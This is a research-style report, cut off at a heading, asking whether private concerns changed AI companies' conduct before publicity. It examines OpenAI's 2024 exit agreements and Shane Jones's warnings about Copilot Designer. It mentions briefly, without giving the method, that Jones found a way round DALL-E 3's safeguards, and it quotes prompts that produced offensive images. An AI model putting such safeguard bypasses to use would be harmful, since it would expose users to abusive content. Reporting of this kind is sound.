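# When private concerns changed nothing at AI companies until they became public: the cases and the evidence

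## The claim, and how each case is tested

Employees of AI companies, and outsiders who study those companies, sometimes believe that a product, contract or internal rule is causing harm or soon will. They can raise the concern with the company through a private channel, meaning any route the public cannot see, such as a manager, the legal department, a board member or a confidential meeting. They can also make it public through the press, a leak, an open letter, a court filing or an online post. Some people who first raised a concern privately say the company did nothing until the concern became public. Critics of the industry have concluded from such accounts about OpenAI (the developer of ChatGPT), Microsoft, Meta and Google that private appeals to AI companies achieve little and that publicity works.

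The claim has a strong and a weak form. The strong form is that AI companies change what they do only when a concern becomes public. A single well-documented change that followed a private conversation, with no public campaign behind it, is enough to refute this. The weak form is that AI companies ignored some particular concerns until somebody published them. One solid case is enough to establish this, but that case wouldn't show how common the pattern is. Someone deciding whether to write to a company or call a reporter mostly wants to know how much publicity raises the chance of a change, and for which sorts of concern, but neither form covers that.

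The strong form also treats publicity as necessary for a company to change, but not as sufficient. Axios' *AI labs don't seem to care that consumers hate them* (2026) cited a Pew finding that half of Americans are more concerned than excited about the use of AI, and reported that this scepticism did not seem to be changing what the industry's chief executives say. The article covers what executives say rather than what companies do, and general unease puts less pressure on a company than a published document about one of its products. Still, a company can receive bad publicity and change nothing, and a fair test has to count those cases.

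### Public criticism or private talks

William Saunders (2024), a former OpenAI employee, came close to the strong form of the claim when he told a US Senate committee that he resigned because he "lost faith that by themselves they will make responsible decisions about AGI". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is the industry's term for AI that can match people across most kinds of work. Saunders wanted the public and the scientific community involved in decisions about risk, and he supported an independent oversight organisation and legal transparency requirements, which together are a wider remedy than press coverage.

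Campaigners have argued for pressure on individual companies. *Announcing The Midas Project* introduced a nonprofit that planned to draw attention to the least responsible AI companies and call on them to catch up with the industry standard. In the Future of Life Institute podcast episode *Why OpenAI Is Trying to Silence Its Critics (with Tyler Johnston)*, the nonprofit's director, Tyler Johnston, discussed how he borrows tactics from animal-rights watchdogs. *Corporate campaigns work*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum (a discussion site about how to do the most good), also draws on animal welfare, and argues that AI safety lacks organisations with permanent staff who keep steady pressure on particular companies. *Fighting scope and frame control from the frontier labs* argues more bluntly that the race between developers leaves too little time, and too many bad incentives, for outsiders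 to be lenient.

This disagreement arose on the same forum when Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, posted a public challenge on behalf of two colleagues, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. OpenAI had published its plan for alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. Bensinger challenged two rival developers, Anthropic and DeepMind, to do the same, and reported Yudkowsky's impression that neither had a plan at all. A reader asked why MIRI had not shown the companies a draft first, which would have been more polite and perhaps more effective. Another commenter, who had interviewed many of the people who post on these forums, objected to making this a norm. They wrote that "the chilling effects would be massive", because checking with the organisation doubles or triples the effort of publishing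 and had already stopped people from saying important things.

Bensinger agreed, though he wanted advance drafts to remain an option and said MIRI had sent the companies many. The best reply he got was that MIRI is a poor example of a nervous critic, because its staff are well known, are paid for this work, and can get an answer from an AI company when most readers cannot. His critic argued that a short email would have taken them little effort and might have corrected the post. That seems right about MIRI, but it doesn't address the worry about less established writers.

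A safety researcher at Google DeepMind expressed the opposite preference in the comments on *Safety researchers should take public stance*, a post on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers write. The post urged safety staff at AI companies to say openly that the race to build superintelligence should stop. The researcher declined, arguing that the statement would either go unnoticed and not matter, or lead colleagues to resent the trouble it might cause, and the researcher would then lose influence inside the company. The researcher thought someone who wanted to shift opinion there would do better to circulate an internal memo or share worrying examples of current AI behaviour in popular internal channels.

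The main opponent in that thread, who has written a book arguing for a global halt, answered that policymakers look to people inside the companies for signs of danger, and are confused about whether the danger is real when staff stay silent. The opponent argued that if a dozen respected employees at one company spoke up, it would change what others there felt able to say, but conceded that for a low-profile researcher, a brave attempt to change the internal culture is probably worth more than a public statement. A commenter who works at Anthropic added that voicing such views internally had brought little social penalty there, but did not expect the same at other companies.

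The two threads are partly about different things. People on the Effective Altruism Forum disagreed about how much criticism would reach anyone if critics had to consult the company first, while people on LessWrong disagreed about which route gets a company to change. Both sides on LessWrong argued from their own experience and their views of how organisations behave, and neither listed concerns and what came of them.

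### The private channels, and one public document

An employee's nearest channel is a manager, who knows the work and can fix small things quickly but seldom has the authority to hold back a product. The legal department deals with contracts and liability. Its lawyers owe their duty to the company, no matter who raises the concern, and legal privilege often allows the company to keep their advice out of court. Some developers also have a safety board, an internal committee that reviews a model or product before release. Depending on its rules, the board can either stop a launch or only advise. The directors oversee the chief executive and can dismiss them, but the directors meet only occasionally and learn most of what they know about the company from the executives they supervise.

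Outside testers, often called red teamers, probe a model for dangerous or unwanted behaviour at the company's invitation, usually under a confidentiality agreement. *Lab Behavior & Industry*, a wiki page and a weak source, puts the testing window at 15 to 30 days and suggests that this may be too short. Staff can report concerns, sometimes anonymously, through a hotline that passes them to a compliance office, but they may never learn the outcome. Outsiders with no contract can write a letter or ask for a meeting.

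Some insiders have said these routes are inadequate. In June 2024 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, including Saunders, published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked companies for a verifiably anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent body with relevant expertise. They also asked companies not to use nondisparagement clauses, which are contract terms that forbid someone to criticise a company, to block criticism about risk. Some signatories wrote that they feared retaliation. The letter is good evidence that its signatories distrusted the existing channels, but much weaker evidence of what happened to any one report made through them.

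A model card, also called a system card, is the document that a developer publishes about a model's abilities and risks. It typically covers the model's purpose, its results on tests (including tests of whether it could help someone do serious harm), and its safeguards. The developer usually chooses the tests and writes up the results, so a card is no substitute for an independent audit. But outsiders can check whether a card exists and when it appeared, so they can tell whether a company kept a promise to publish one with every major release.

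### Five questions

The claim is that a company ignored a warning, a newspaper printed it, and the company gave in. Each part of this account can be wrong even if the others are right, so this report tests them with five questions.

1. Who raised what, and through which private channel?
2. What did the company do about it before publication?
3. What became public, and who published it?
4. What did the company change, and how soon?
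5. What else could have caused the change?

The first question matters because a case in which the critic went straight to the press cannot show that a private approach failed, though it may show a good deal about the effect of publicity. The content of the complaint matters too. A company may have received a vague worry in private and a precise, documented complaint in public, in which case the added precision may partly explain its response.

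The usual answer to the second question, "ignored", covers very different conduct. The company may have left a message unread, considered it and refused, made a partial fix that did not satisfy the person who complained, or begun a slow repair without telling anyone. A refusal from one office of a large company also does not establish that anyone with the power to decide heard the concern. Publicity can work simply by bringing the problem to such a person's attention, rather than by embarrassing the company.

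On the third question, a change is easier to connect to a publication when it matches what was published. If a newspaper prints a contract clause and the company then deletes that clause, the evidence of a link is stronger than if general criticism precedes a general reform.

Timing can at best suggest that publicity caused a change. A shorter gap between publication and change leaves room for fewer other events, but a very fast change can also mean that the company had nearly finished the work and merely announced it early. Nobody can observe what would have happened had the concern stayed private, so the practical alternative is to look for rival explanations, such as a new law, a lawsuit, a release the company had already planned, or the departure of valued staff. Credit is also hard to divide when private and public efforts run side by side. *Corporate campaigns work* describes this in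 animal-welfare campaigns, where some advocates build professional relationships with companies while others use petitions, protests and bad press.

The fourth question is whether the company made a substantive change, meaning a change in what it does, such as a contract, a product, a written rule or a published document. An apology does not count, and neither does a promise until the company carries it out. If an executive posts that the company will rewrite a rule, that counts only once staff and outsiders can read the new rule. The distinction matters more when a concern is public because, as Johnston argues in *Being mindful of the incentives created by pressure campaigns*, campaigns work on a company's reputation and so can easily reward it for looking better instead of being better. They can also punish the wrong thing. His example is a campaign whose advertisements quoted AI leaders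 on the catastrophic risks of their own technology, which he thinks might teach them to stop talking about those risks.

A company's promise can be worth something. *Corporate campaigns work* reports that, of the companies that had pledged to stop using eggs from caged hens by the end of the previous year, 88% had done so. That figure comes from an advocate and concerns another industry. Those pledges also had a deadline and covered something people can count. An AI company's promise to "do better" on transparency has neither feature, so outsiders would struggle to say when the company had broken it.

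### Grades of evidence

The answers to the five questions rest on three grades of evidence. Documentary evidence is company papers, emails, filings or statements that people can read or that the company has confirmed. A named account is testimony from an identified person with first-hand knowledge. An anonymous account is a news organisation's report of what people it does not name told it.

Documents rank highest because anyone can check the wording and the date. But an email can prove that somebody sent a warning without showing whether the recipient took it seriously. People who leak documents choose which ones to leak, and as a document, a company's statement about its motives proves only that the company made it. A named witness risks their reputation and can face questions from reporters or senators, but may have a grievance and has usually seen only part of the company. With an anonymous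 account, readers depend on the news organisation to have checked who the source is and what they could have known. Several anonymous sources who agree are better than one, unless they all heard the story from the same colleague.

This report grades the evidence for each step separately, because it often varies within a single case. The Right to Warn letter is public, so anyone can verify what it demands. But Time reported that six of its thirteen signatories were anonymous, which makes the experiences behind their signatures much harder to examine.

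The private stage is usually the worst documented. Much of it happens in conversation, and the emails are on the company's own servers. Contracts also keep people quiet. Digital Trends quoted the letter's argument that current and former employees are among the few people who can hold these companies to account, but that broad confidentiality agreements get in their way. Someone who still hopes to persuade an employer also has good reason not to publish evidence against it. The eventual public account often comes from the person whose approach failed, and the company may respond with a sentence from its press office or not at all. Private approaches that succeed may leave no public trace, which creates selection bias because the known cases may differ systematically from the unknown ones.

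Even an unusually open record can be incomplete. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, shared a draft of his essay "Planning for AGI and beyond" with an outside critic before publication. The critic later published *Comments on OpenAI's "Planning for AGI and beyond"*, which shows Altman's draft, the critic's private comments and the final text side by side. Readers can see which passages changed after the critic objected, except in the parts of the draft that Altman asked the critic to redact.

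## OpenAI's exit agreements and the threat to vested equity

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise the company, and warned them that they could lose their equity if they refused. Some resisted in private, but OpenAI held to its demand. Within a week of the first press report, it dropped the clause and released most of the people who had signed it. Former employees leaked hundreds of pages of contracts and emails, so outsiders can see much more of what happened in private than in most such disputes. OpenAI's executives say they had already begun to fix the paperwork before any reporter wrote about it, and this is the main reason it is hard to credit publicity with the change.

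### How the agreements worked

Employees of young technology companies usually take part of their pay as equity, a stake in the company. Business Insider explained that they accept a lower salary because the stake could be worth millions if the company succeeds. Equity "vests" on a schedule set by the contract, and employees assume that vested equity is theirs for good, like salary already paid. At OpenAI, then worth about $80 billion, equity often made up most of what a person expected to earn. It took the form of "profit participation units", which carried a right to a capped share of profits but no vote.

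New staff signed papers saying that if they left, they would have to sign a "general release" within 60 days or lose these units, even the vested ones. A general release ordinarily waives legal claims against the employer, so even someone who read the condition carefully had little reason to worry about it. The release that OpenAI gave departing employees went much further. Kelsey Piper, a Vox reporter who had seen it, reported in *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't* (2024) that it forbade former employees to criticise the company for the rest of their lives, and that even acknowledging the agreement existed was a breach of it.

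*Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a LessWrong post published shortly afterwards, reproduced the main passages. The signatory promised to keep the terms confidential "now and forever", to make no "disparaging, defamatory, libelous, or derogatory statements" calculated to harm OpenAI's reputation, and to pay for any damage that a breach caused. The post also interpreted a clause against "interfering" with OpenAI's relationships with staff, suppliers and investors as a ban on almost anything that might make the company less valuable. Jacob Hilton, a former employee who had signed one of the agreements, thought this was a serious misreading and that the clause prohibited only the theft of business relationships. Its writers acknowledged that they were not lawyers and that he might be right, but the ban on disparaging statements applied under either reading.

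The secrecy term made it hard for anyone to object to the agreement's other terms. People who had signed could not warn former colleagues, so many current employees did not know what they would face when they left. Outsiders could easily mistake a former employee's silence for contentment.

OpenAI also controlled when people could sell their units. Equity in a private company has no public market, so holders must usually wait for a tender offer, in which the company allows current and former staff to sell. OpenAI's documents gave it complete discretion over who could take part. By excluding someone, the company could make their units nearly useless for years without taking any away.

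### What leavers tried in private

In two cases that Vox reviewed, the exit documents expired after seven days, although OpenAI's own rule allowed 60. When one employee asked for another week to study them, a representative emailed back that the agreement "requires your signature within 7 days". OpenAI told another employee, who had asked for two more weeks, that refusing to sign "could impact your equity" and that the company was "just doing things by the book". Vox consulted four employment law experts about that last remark and quoted one, Chambord Benton-Hayes, who called a threat to take back vested equity "egregious and unusual".

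Most departing employees gave in. The clearest private objection in the leaked papers came from one who declined to sign, hired a lawyer and challenged the legality of the arrangement. His objection changed only the form of the threat. OpenAI did not defend the original threat, but sent him new documents that would exclude him from future tender offers unless he signed.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI that spring, also refused. He wrote that he had quit "due to losing confidence that it would behave responsibly around the time of AGI", and he believed that refusing the agreement meant giving up a very large sum. Because he had not signed, he could confirm in public what it would have cost him to keep his freedom to speak. The leaver with the lawyer had also refused, so accounts that present Kokotajlo as the only person to do so are inaccurate. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for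 OpenAI* lists three more former employees, Gretchen Krueger, Cullen O'Keefe and Evan Hubinger, who either did not sign or were never offered the agreement.

These emails are good evidence of how OpenAI treated people who resisted, but weaker evidence that its leaders heard a concern and ignored it. The departing employees were arguing about their own terms, and the published messages contain no request that OpenAI abolish the clause for everyone. The staff who replied handled departures and may have had no power to change the policy. Still, OpenAI had imposed the secrecy clause and the short deadlines, which left little room for a joint complaint.

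### From 17 to 23 May 2024

Piper published her report on Friday 17 May, a few days after OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and his colleague Jan Leike had resigned as leaders of its long-term safety team. Many readers were already wondering why people who left the company said so little. OpenAI did not comment before publication. Afterwards, a spokesperson told Piper that the company had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people refused to sign. Her sources took this to be a new policy. When she asked whether it was, the spokesperson replied, "This statement reflects reality."

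On Saturday 18 May Altman acknowledged on X that the exit documents had contained a provision about "potential equity cancellation". He apologised and wrote "i did not know this was happening and i should have". He added that a team had been correcting the standard paperwork for about a month, and that any former employee worried about an old agreement could contact him to have it fixed. This dealt with the threat to equity but left the ban on criticism in place for everyone who had signed, unless they contacted him individually.

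In a leaked message to staff, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote that the provision dated from 2019. He said the team "did catch this ~month ago", and he took the blame for how long it had lasted.

On Wednesday 22 May, Vox published the documents, with the names of the executives who had signed them. Kwon and Diane Yoon, until recently the vice president for personnel, had signed a separation letter that explicitly stated that departing employees would lose their vested units unless they signed a release within 60 days. Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, had signed the secret agreement with the lifelong ban. Altman had signed the incorporation documents of the holding company that manages OpenAI's equity on 10 April 2023, and all three signatures on the signature page were his. These incorporation documents included the 60-day condition, a power to reduce a dismissed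 employee's vested equity to zero, and discretion over who could sell.

By then OpenAI had gone further than Altman's post, telling Vox by email that it was contacting former employees who had signed a standard exit agreement and releasing them from the ban. In a fuller statement, which Vox added that evening, the company said it would remove nondisparagement clauses from its standard exit papers and release everyone who had already signed, "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual".

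OpenAI sent the messages to former employees on Thursday 23 May. In the memo, which CNBC viewed and quoted, OpenAI stated that it had not cancelled and would not cancel any vested units, whether or not the recipient had signed the exit agreement. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported that the company confirmed the release covered a majority of past employees and that it had also told current staff.

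A mutual clause forbids both sides to disparage each other. OpenAI had an understandable reason to keep these clauses in force, since releasing only the former employee would have left the company still bound. But the people who negotiate such terms tend to be senior, and senior people usually know the most. Piper later wrote that the exception for mutual clauses covered Sutskever, and probably also the group who left to found Anthropic.

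### Whether OpenAI would have changed the papers anyway

If Kwon and Altman were right about the dates, OpenAI began fixing the agreements around mid-April 2024, a month before anything appeared in the press, and publicity sped up a change that was already coming. The leaked papers make this hard to accept in full. The emails pressing departing employees to sign date from the same spring, though Vox did not give the days, and some may have come before the discovery. But Lightcap's signature is on exit papers with the old terms dated 29 April, after the team had supposedly caught the problem. OpenAI has also said that it discovered the problem in February and began revisions in April. If so, for at least two months it kept sending out terms it knew were wrong. A dated draft of the new paperwork would have settled when the changes began, but OpenAI did not offer one with its apologies.

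Altman described work on the standard forms, which future leavers would sign, and offered past leavers only a conversation with him. The general release of people who had already signed first appears in OpenAI's statements for the report of 22 May, when the company knew that Vox had the documents. So even a reader who accepts everything the executives said has good reason to think publicity caused the release. The evidence that publicity caused the promise about equity is nearly as good, because the company made it within hours of the first report and Piper's sources had understood the policy to be the opposite. The evidence is weakest for the new standard paperwork, which OpenAI may have been planning to introduce anyway.

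Pressure from staff is the most serious rival explanation. Sources inside the company told Vox that the first report had set off a "firestorm" there, and Bloomberg described employees raising concerns after they read it. These employees held the same equity units and would face the same documents when they left. OpenAI was competing hard for researchers and may have feared its employees' anger more than bad headlines. But many of them had learned about the terms from the press, so staff pressure looks more like the way publicity worked than an alternative to it. It also means that internal complaints played a part once staff knew about the terms.

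OpenAI's legal position was also weak. In February 2023 the US labour board had ruled against severance agreements that imposed broad confidentiality and nondisparagement terms on ordinary employees. Beth Barnes, who had signed OpenAI's agreement and now leads research at METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, wrote in the comments on *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* that, according to legal advice she had received, a court would probably not enforce it. OpenAI's lawyers may well have reached the same view. But the company kept the clause for more than a year after the ruling, and the departing employee who raised the problem through a lawyer received only the threat about tender offers.

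Private objections could have mattered more than it seems. Kwon did not say what had led his team to look at the provision in April. Kokotajlo's refusal or the lawyer's letter could have prompted the review. Nothing in the published papers connects them to it, but if either did, a private objection was slowly having an effect before the press coverage began.

### What Altman knew

Altman had signed the incorporation documents that made vested equity conditional on a release. Thirteen months later, he apologised for the provision and wrote that he had not known about it. Gizmodo took the leak to suggest that he did know. That is a reasonable suspicion, but his signature shows only that he approved the documents, and some chief executives sign long papers prepared by lawyers without reading them. The lifelong ban on criticism was in a separate agreement, which Lightcap signed, so Altman might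 have known that OpenAI could cancel equity without knowing that staff were using that power to stop departing employees from criticising the company. However, his post denied knowledge of the threat to equity as well. When Vox asked the company how the clauses could have got into the incorporation documents without his knowledge, Kwon apologised but did not answer the question.

Fortune (2025) reported that in April 2025 Todor Markov, a former OpenAI researcher who had moved to Anthropic, submitted a three-page declaration with a brief that former employees wanted to file in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Markov called Altman "a person of low integrity" who had "directly lied to employees" about how much he knew of the agreements and how involved he was in them. According to Futurism, the declaration concerned an all-staff meeting where Altman said he did not know about the clause,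 shortly before Vox published the papers with his signature.

Markov is a good witness to what Altman told employees. His conclusion about what Altman knew appears to rest on the same leaked documents everyone else has read, so it should not count as independent proof. He was also working for a competitor when he made the declaration. The court refused permission to file the brief, finding that it contained factual assertions and did not help with the legal questions then before the judge. The court did not decide whether Markov's account was true.

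The documents make it hard to believe that Altman knew nothing, but they do not prove that he knew about the pressure on individual departing employees. What he knew matters less for judging private channels than it did for his reputation, because Kwon and Lightcap had both signed papers that plainly set out the terms. Senior management therefore had the facts, whether or not anyone considered them.

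### Who was free to speak afterwards

A promise to release people from non-disparagement agreements does little for those who do not hear of it or cannot rely on it. At the end of May 2024, *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* estimated that more than 500 people might have signed the agreements, and found only five who had publicly reported their release. Its main concern was former employees who had gone on to evaluate AI models or advise governments, and who might still be bound not to criticise OpenAI. It invited anyone who was free to criticise the company to say so, so that silence from the others would be evidence that they might still be bound.

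Piper replied in the comments that she was "quite confident the contract has been widely retracted". About half a dozen former employees she had known before the change had told her they had been released, and many others had since confirmed the same. Apart from people with mutual clauses, she knew of nobody who had signed after 2019 and not received an email releasing them. People who had signed earlier did not reliably get one, but OpenAI's personnel department released them if they asked. One former employee, who had been at the company in 2017, gave an apparently unintended reason for the quiet. The email lifted the ban on criticism, but this person thought the duty to keep the agreement secret might still apply, and wrote back for permission before mentioning it to anyone.

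Piper's account is more convincing because she had sources among the people concerned and had offered the rest a private way to contact her. She also reasonably argued that holding back many of the releases would have been hard to hide and gained OpenAI little.

The legal force of the emails is less clear. Barnes reported that OpenAI had informally released her from the bans on criticizing the company and recruiting its staff, and had said it did "not intend to enforce" similar terms in other papers she had signed. The original agreement allowed changes only in a document signed by both parties. OpenAI would have had a hard time suing anyone after what it had told the press, but a cautious person with a large stake might have wanted a signed document rather than an email.

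Barnes also doubted that the clause had kept most people quiet. She thought ordinary confidentiality agreements had more effect, because they cover anything a person learned inside the company. She thought the same of the informal ways an AI company can make life harder for a critic or the critic's friends. OpenAI's change left both in place. It was narrower than the headlines suggested, because it restored only the freedom to criticise the company on the basis of public information.

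OpenAI also still controlled share sales at the end of the week. Vox asked whether the company had used that control against former employees or planned to. A spokesperson answered that former employees had historically been able to sell "at the same price regardless of where they work" and that the company did not expect this to change. The spokesperson did not mention that the former employee who had a lawyer had faced exclusion from sales for refusing to sign.

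### Later pressure and new rules

The Right to Warn letter appeared on 4 June 2024. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* quoted the New York Times, which reported that some of the people behind the letter, including Kokotajlo, had complained to it of hardball tactics at OpenAI such as the exit agreements. Among other things, the signatories asked companies not to punish risk-related criticism by interfering with any vested financial benefit, wording broad enough to cover tender offers. They also asked companies to protect employees who take confidential information about risks to the public after other routes have failed.

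OpenAI made a concession on share sales that same month, telling staff that current and former employees could take part in future tender offers on equal terms. In July, anonymous whistleblowers alleged in a complaint to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US securities regulator, that besides restraining public criticism, OpenAI's agreements had required staff to get the company's consent before giving information to federal authorities and to waive their right to government whistleblower rewards. OpenAI replied that its policies protected lawful disclosures and that it had already removed the nondisparagement terms. Such an allegation has more legal weight than a complaint about unfairness, because federal rules forbid companies from obstructing employees who want to report possible securities violations.

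Later in July, five US senators wrote to Altman with questions about safety, including one about OpenAI's promise of computing power for alignment research. They asked him to confirm that the company would not enforce permanent nondisparagement agreements, and to remove any other terms that could penalise critics, giving exclusion from tender offers as an example. At the start of August, Altman replied on X that OpenAI had voided the nondisparagement terms in May, as well as the provisions that let it cancel vested equity. His post did not mention tender offers. In October, OpenAI published its policy on raising concerns, in which it offers employees internal ways to complain, including an anonymous hotline, and promises not to retaliate against them. Outsiders can now read the policy, which they could not do with the old exit papers, but they cannot tell from the text alone how OpenAI treats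 employees who use it.

In the summer of 2024, Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, made a similar accusation against Anthropic. He wrote on the site that he knew from private information that the company had asked at least some employees to sign nondisparagement agreements that they had to keep secret. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, replied there in July. He said that Anthropic had never linked such terms to vested equity, but had included them by default in severance agreements and in some contracts outside the United States. He said the company had been removing them since 1 June. He told people who had signed that they were free to say so, and that Anthropic would not enforce the terms against anyone who wanted to raise a safety concern.

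By this account, Anthropic's terms were milder because nobody stood to lose equity they had already earned. If McCandlish's date is right, the company began its review about a week after OpenAI's reversal and before Habryka's post. That would be an example of publicity about one company changing the conduct of another. But the date rests on Anthropic's word, and the statement that former staff could speak about their agreements came only after a public accusation against the company.

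California has since enacted part of what the Right to Warn signatories wanted. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. The law forbids developers of the most advanced models to adopt or enforce contracts that stop certain employees from reporting a catastrophic danger or a violation of the act. This protection covers reports to the state attorney general, federal authorities, or people inside the company with the power to investigate. The largest developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, give each person who reports a monthly update on the company's response, and brief officers and directors every quarter.

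These duties address the complaints that privately raised concerns never reach the right people and that the person who raised them never learns the outcome. But the protection covers only employees whose work is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents, and it does not cover disclosures to the press. A former engineer who wants to criticise an AI company in a newspaper still depends on the wording of the exit agreement and on any older protections the law gives all employees.

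## A Microsoft engineer's warnings about Copilot Designer

Shane Jones, a software engineering lead at Microsoft, began warning the company in December 2023 about violent and sexualised pictures from OpenAI's image model and from Copilot Designer, a Microsoft tool built on that model that anyone could test. CNBC reported his warnings on 6 March 2024. By 8 March Microsoft had blocked several of the prompts (users' written requests) that had produced the pictures.

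Copilot Designer made its pictures with DALL-E 3, a model from OpenAI, Microsoft's close business partner. OpenAI told GeekWire, a technology news site, that it had tried to filter the most explicit material out of the training data, and that its own products also refused some prompts and checked every picture before the user saw it. Microsoft had separate filters for Copilot Designer. A bad picture could therefore be the fault of OpenAI's model or of Microsoft's filters, and each company could plausibly regard a complaint as partly the other's responsibility.

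### What Jones reported inside the company

Jones did the testing in his spare time. His job involved AI products for Microsoft's retail customers, according to ABC 17 News' *Microsoft engineer sounds alarm on AI image-generator to US officials*. But Axios' *Whistleblowers call out AI's flaws* (2024) reported that Microsoft said he was not on any of its red teams.

On 1 December 2023 Jones told his leadership team that he had found a way round some of DALL-E 3's safeguards. They asked him to report the flaw through Report It Now, Microsoft's internal system for security incidents. He received a reply that day, which he later gave to GeekWire. The person handling the report wrote that it didn't seem to affect Microsoft's network or user accounts, referred him to the OpenAI website, and ended, "I am proceeding with case closure." Jones sent the details to OpenAI through its website on 9 December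 and heard nothing.

Five days later Jones posted an open letter on LinkedIn, which Microsoft owns, urging OpenAI's board to suspend DALL-E 3. He promptly told his managers, because Microsoft had an observer on that board. His manager then told him that the legal department demanded he delete the post immediately and would email its reasons. Jones deleted it. He later wrote to Microsoft's board, attaching his earlier letters, that the lawyers had refused to communicate with him directly (Jones, 2024, *Microsoft Governance and Responsible AI Concerns*). He still did not know whether Microsoft had shared his open letter with OpenAI's directors. Thurrott's *Microsoft Engineer Says Copilot Needs Better Safeguards Against Violent Content* puts the LinkedIn post in January, but Jones's own copy is dated 14 December.

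Jones is the only source for the demand to delete the post, and he heard it second-hand from his manager. The Microsoft statements that GeekWire quoted do not address it. Jones also waited only five days for OpenAI to respond before publicly asking it to withdraw a major product. A legal department might well object to an employee publicly attacking a partner's product, whatever it thought of the risk, but that would not explain why the lawyers never answered his questions.

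On 30 January 2024 Jones wrote to two US senators, a member of the House of Representatives and the attorney general of Washington state, where Microsoft has its headquarters. Sexually explicit fake pictures of the singer Taylor Swift had spread online the week before, and the news site 404 Media had traced them to a group that used Microsoft's Designer among other tools. Jones presented the pictures as an example of the abuse he had feared. He also met staff of the Senate Commerce Committee.

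In response to the January letter, Microsoft said it had investigated Jones's technique and found that it "did not bypass our safety filters" in any of its image products. Microsoft also said a senior product leader had passed his feedback to OpenAI. OpenAI said the technique did not get past its safety systems either. Jones did not publish the details, as Neowin's *A Microsoft AI engineer claims he found security guardrail issues* noted, so outsiders cannot judge who was right.

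His next complaint was easier to check. On 14 February he posted a long message on Senior Leader Connection, an internal Microsoft forum, and by his count it drew more than 70,000 views. He now wrote mainly about Copilot Designer and pictures that took no special technique to produce. The prompt "car accident" had produced a picture of a woman in her underwear kneeling in front of the car. "Pro choice" routinely produced pictures he called insensitive or alarming. He wrote that a request for teenagers playing assassins with assault rifles produced endless photo-realistic examples, and that he had reported this problem before. He credited the filters with catching most scenes of widespread gun violence and blood.

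Jones wanted Microsoft to take Copilot Designer off the market until it fixed these problems. When Microsoft refused, he suggested it at least add warnings to the product and change the rating of its Android app from "E for Everyone" to "Mature 17+". Jones wrote in his letters of 6 March that Microsoft had done neither.

Microsoft considered much of what Jones raised privately rather than ignoring it. The company investigated his December report and rejected it, managers responsible for Copilot Designer met him in person, and his largest request was considered and refused. The evidence that private reporting failed is strongest for the individual prompts, because Jones had described them precisely and some still worked weeks later.

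### Two accounts of the reporting channels

In January, Microsoft said it had "robust internal reporting channels" and had recommended that Jones use them before going public. Its response in March was similar. In a statement to CNBC, quoted by Thurrott, it said it encouraged employees to use these channels so that it could "appropriately validate and test their concerns". It told Axios that it had also pointed Jones to the product's feedback tools.

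Jones had used the channels, as the reply of 1 December shows. In his letter to the board, he wrote that the Office of Responsible AI, which sets Microsoft's rules in this area, took reports through an email address that forwarded to five employees. He said that people who wrote to it received no tracking number and that he knew of no deadline for a response. A senior leader for Copilot Designer, he wrote, had told him that the office did not forward reports about the product to the product's team. Jones contrasted this with Microsoft's well-developed system of reporting and training for cyber security threats.

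These claims come from one employee with a grievance, but they are specific. Microsoft could have rebutted them by describing how it tracked a report, yet its published replies were general. Josh McDuffie, an artist outside the company, made a similar complaint. According to The Decoder's *Microsoft makes changes to its AI image generator* (2024), he had found prompts that made the tool draw the mutilated heads of well-known politicians, and said he had been reporting the problem to Microsoft for weeks without a reply.

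If Jones was right about the email address, some of his reports may never have reached anyone who could change a filter. Press coverage would then have helped partly by informing those people. But this can't be the whole explanation, because he had also met the product's managers and posted the examples on a forum meant for senior leaders.

### The letters of 6 March and the blocked prompts

On 6 March Jones wrote to Lina Khan, who chaired the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, and asked the agency to help warn the public, especially parents and teachers, about Copilot Designer. The same day he asked a committee of Microsoft's board for three independent inquiries, into the deletion of his LinkedIn post, the marketing of AI products without disclosing known risks, and the company's system for reporting AI incidents. He included a link to more than 200 pictures.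 He shared the letters with CNBC, and according to CNN he also posted his letter to Khan on LinkedIn.

CNBC also made similar pictures itself. Avram Piltch, an editor who tried the tool that day for the Tom's Hardware article *Microsoft engineer begs FTC to stop Copilot's offensive image generator*, got a picture of a pistol branded with Elsa, the Disney character. When he typed "Jewish boss", nearly all the pictures were antisemitic stereotypes.

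Two days later CNBC found that Copilot no longer accepted "pro choice", "pro life" or "four twenty", a slang term for cannabis. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Scrambles To Block Copilot From Creating Nightmarish Images* adds that Microsoft had blocked the misspelling "pro choce" as well. Copilot also refused to show teenagers or children playing assassins with assault rifles, and displayed a new warning that users could lose access for repeated violations. Stuff (2024), a South African technology site, tried the three blocked phrases, and Copilot refused them too.

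CNBC could still use Copilot Designer to generate images of car crashes with pools of blood and mutilated faces, and of Disney characters that probably infringed copyright. The prompt "automobile accident" still produced images of women in revealing, lacy clothing sitting on wrecked cars. Jones had used almost the same example in his February post and put it near the top of his letter to the FTC.

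Windows Central's *Microsoft censors Copilot following employee whistleblowing* reports that Copilot refused the bare phrase "automobile accident" but made pictures when asked in a polite question. None of the pictures showed women in lacy clothing. Image generators give different pictures each time, so these few attempts do not prove that Microsoft had fixed the problem between the two tests.

Windows Central also got a refusal when it made a harmless request for "an image of a pro life person", with a message that some words might be "automatically blocked". At least some of the change was therefore a word filter, which blocked harmless requests along with harmful ones and left the underlying model as it was. In his December letter to OpenAI, Jones had argued that adding filters to a dangerous model after its release was not enough, and that the harmful material should be removed from the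 training data.

### How strong the link to publicity is

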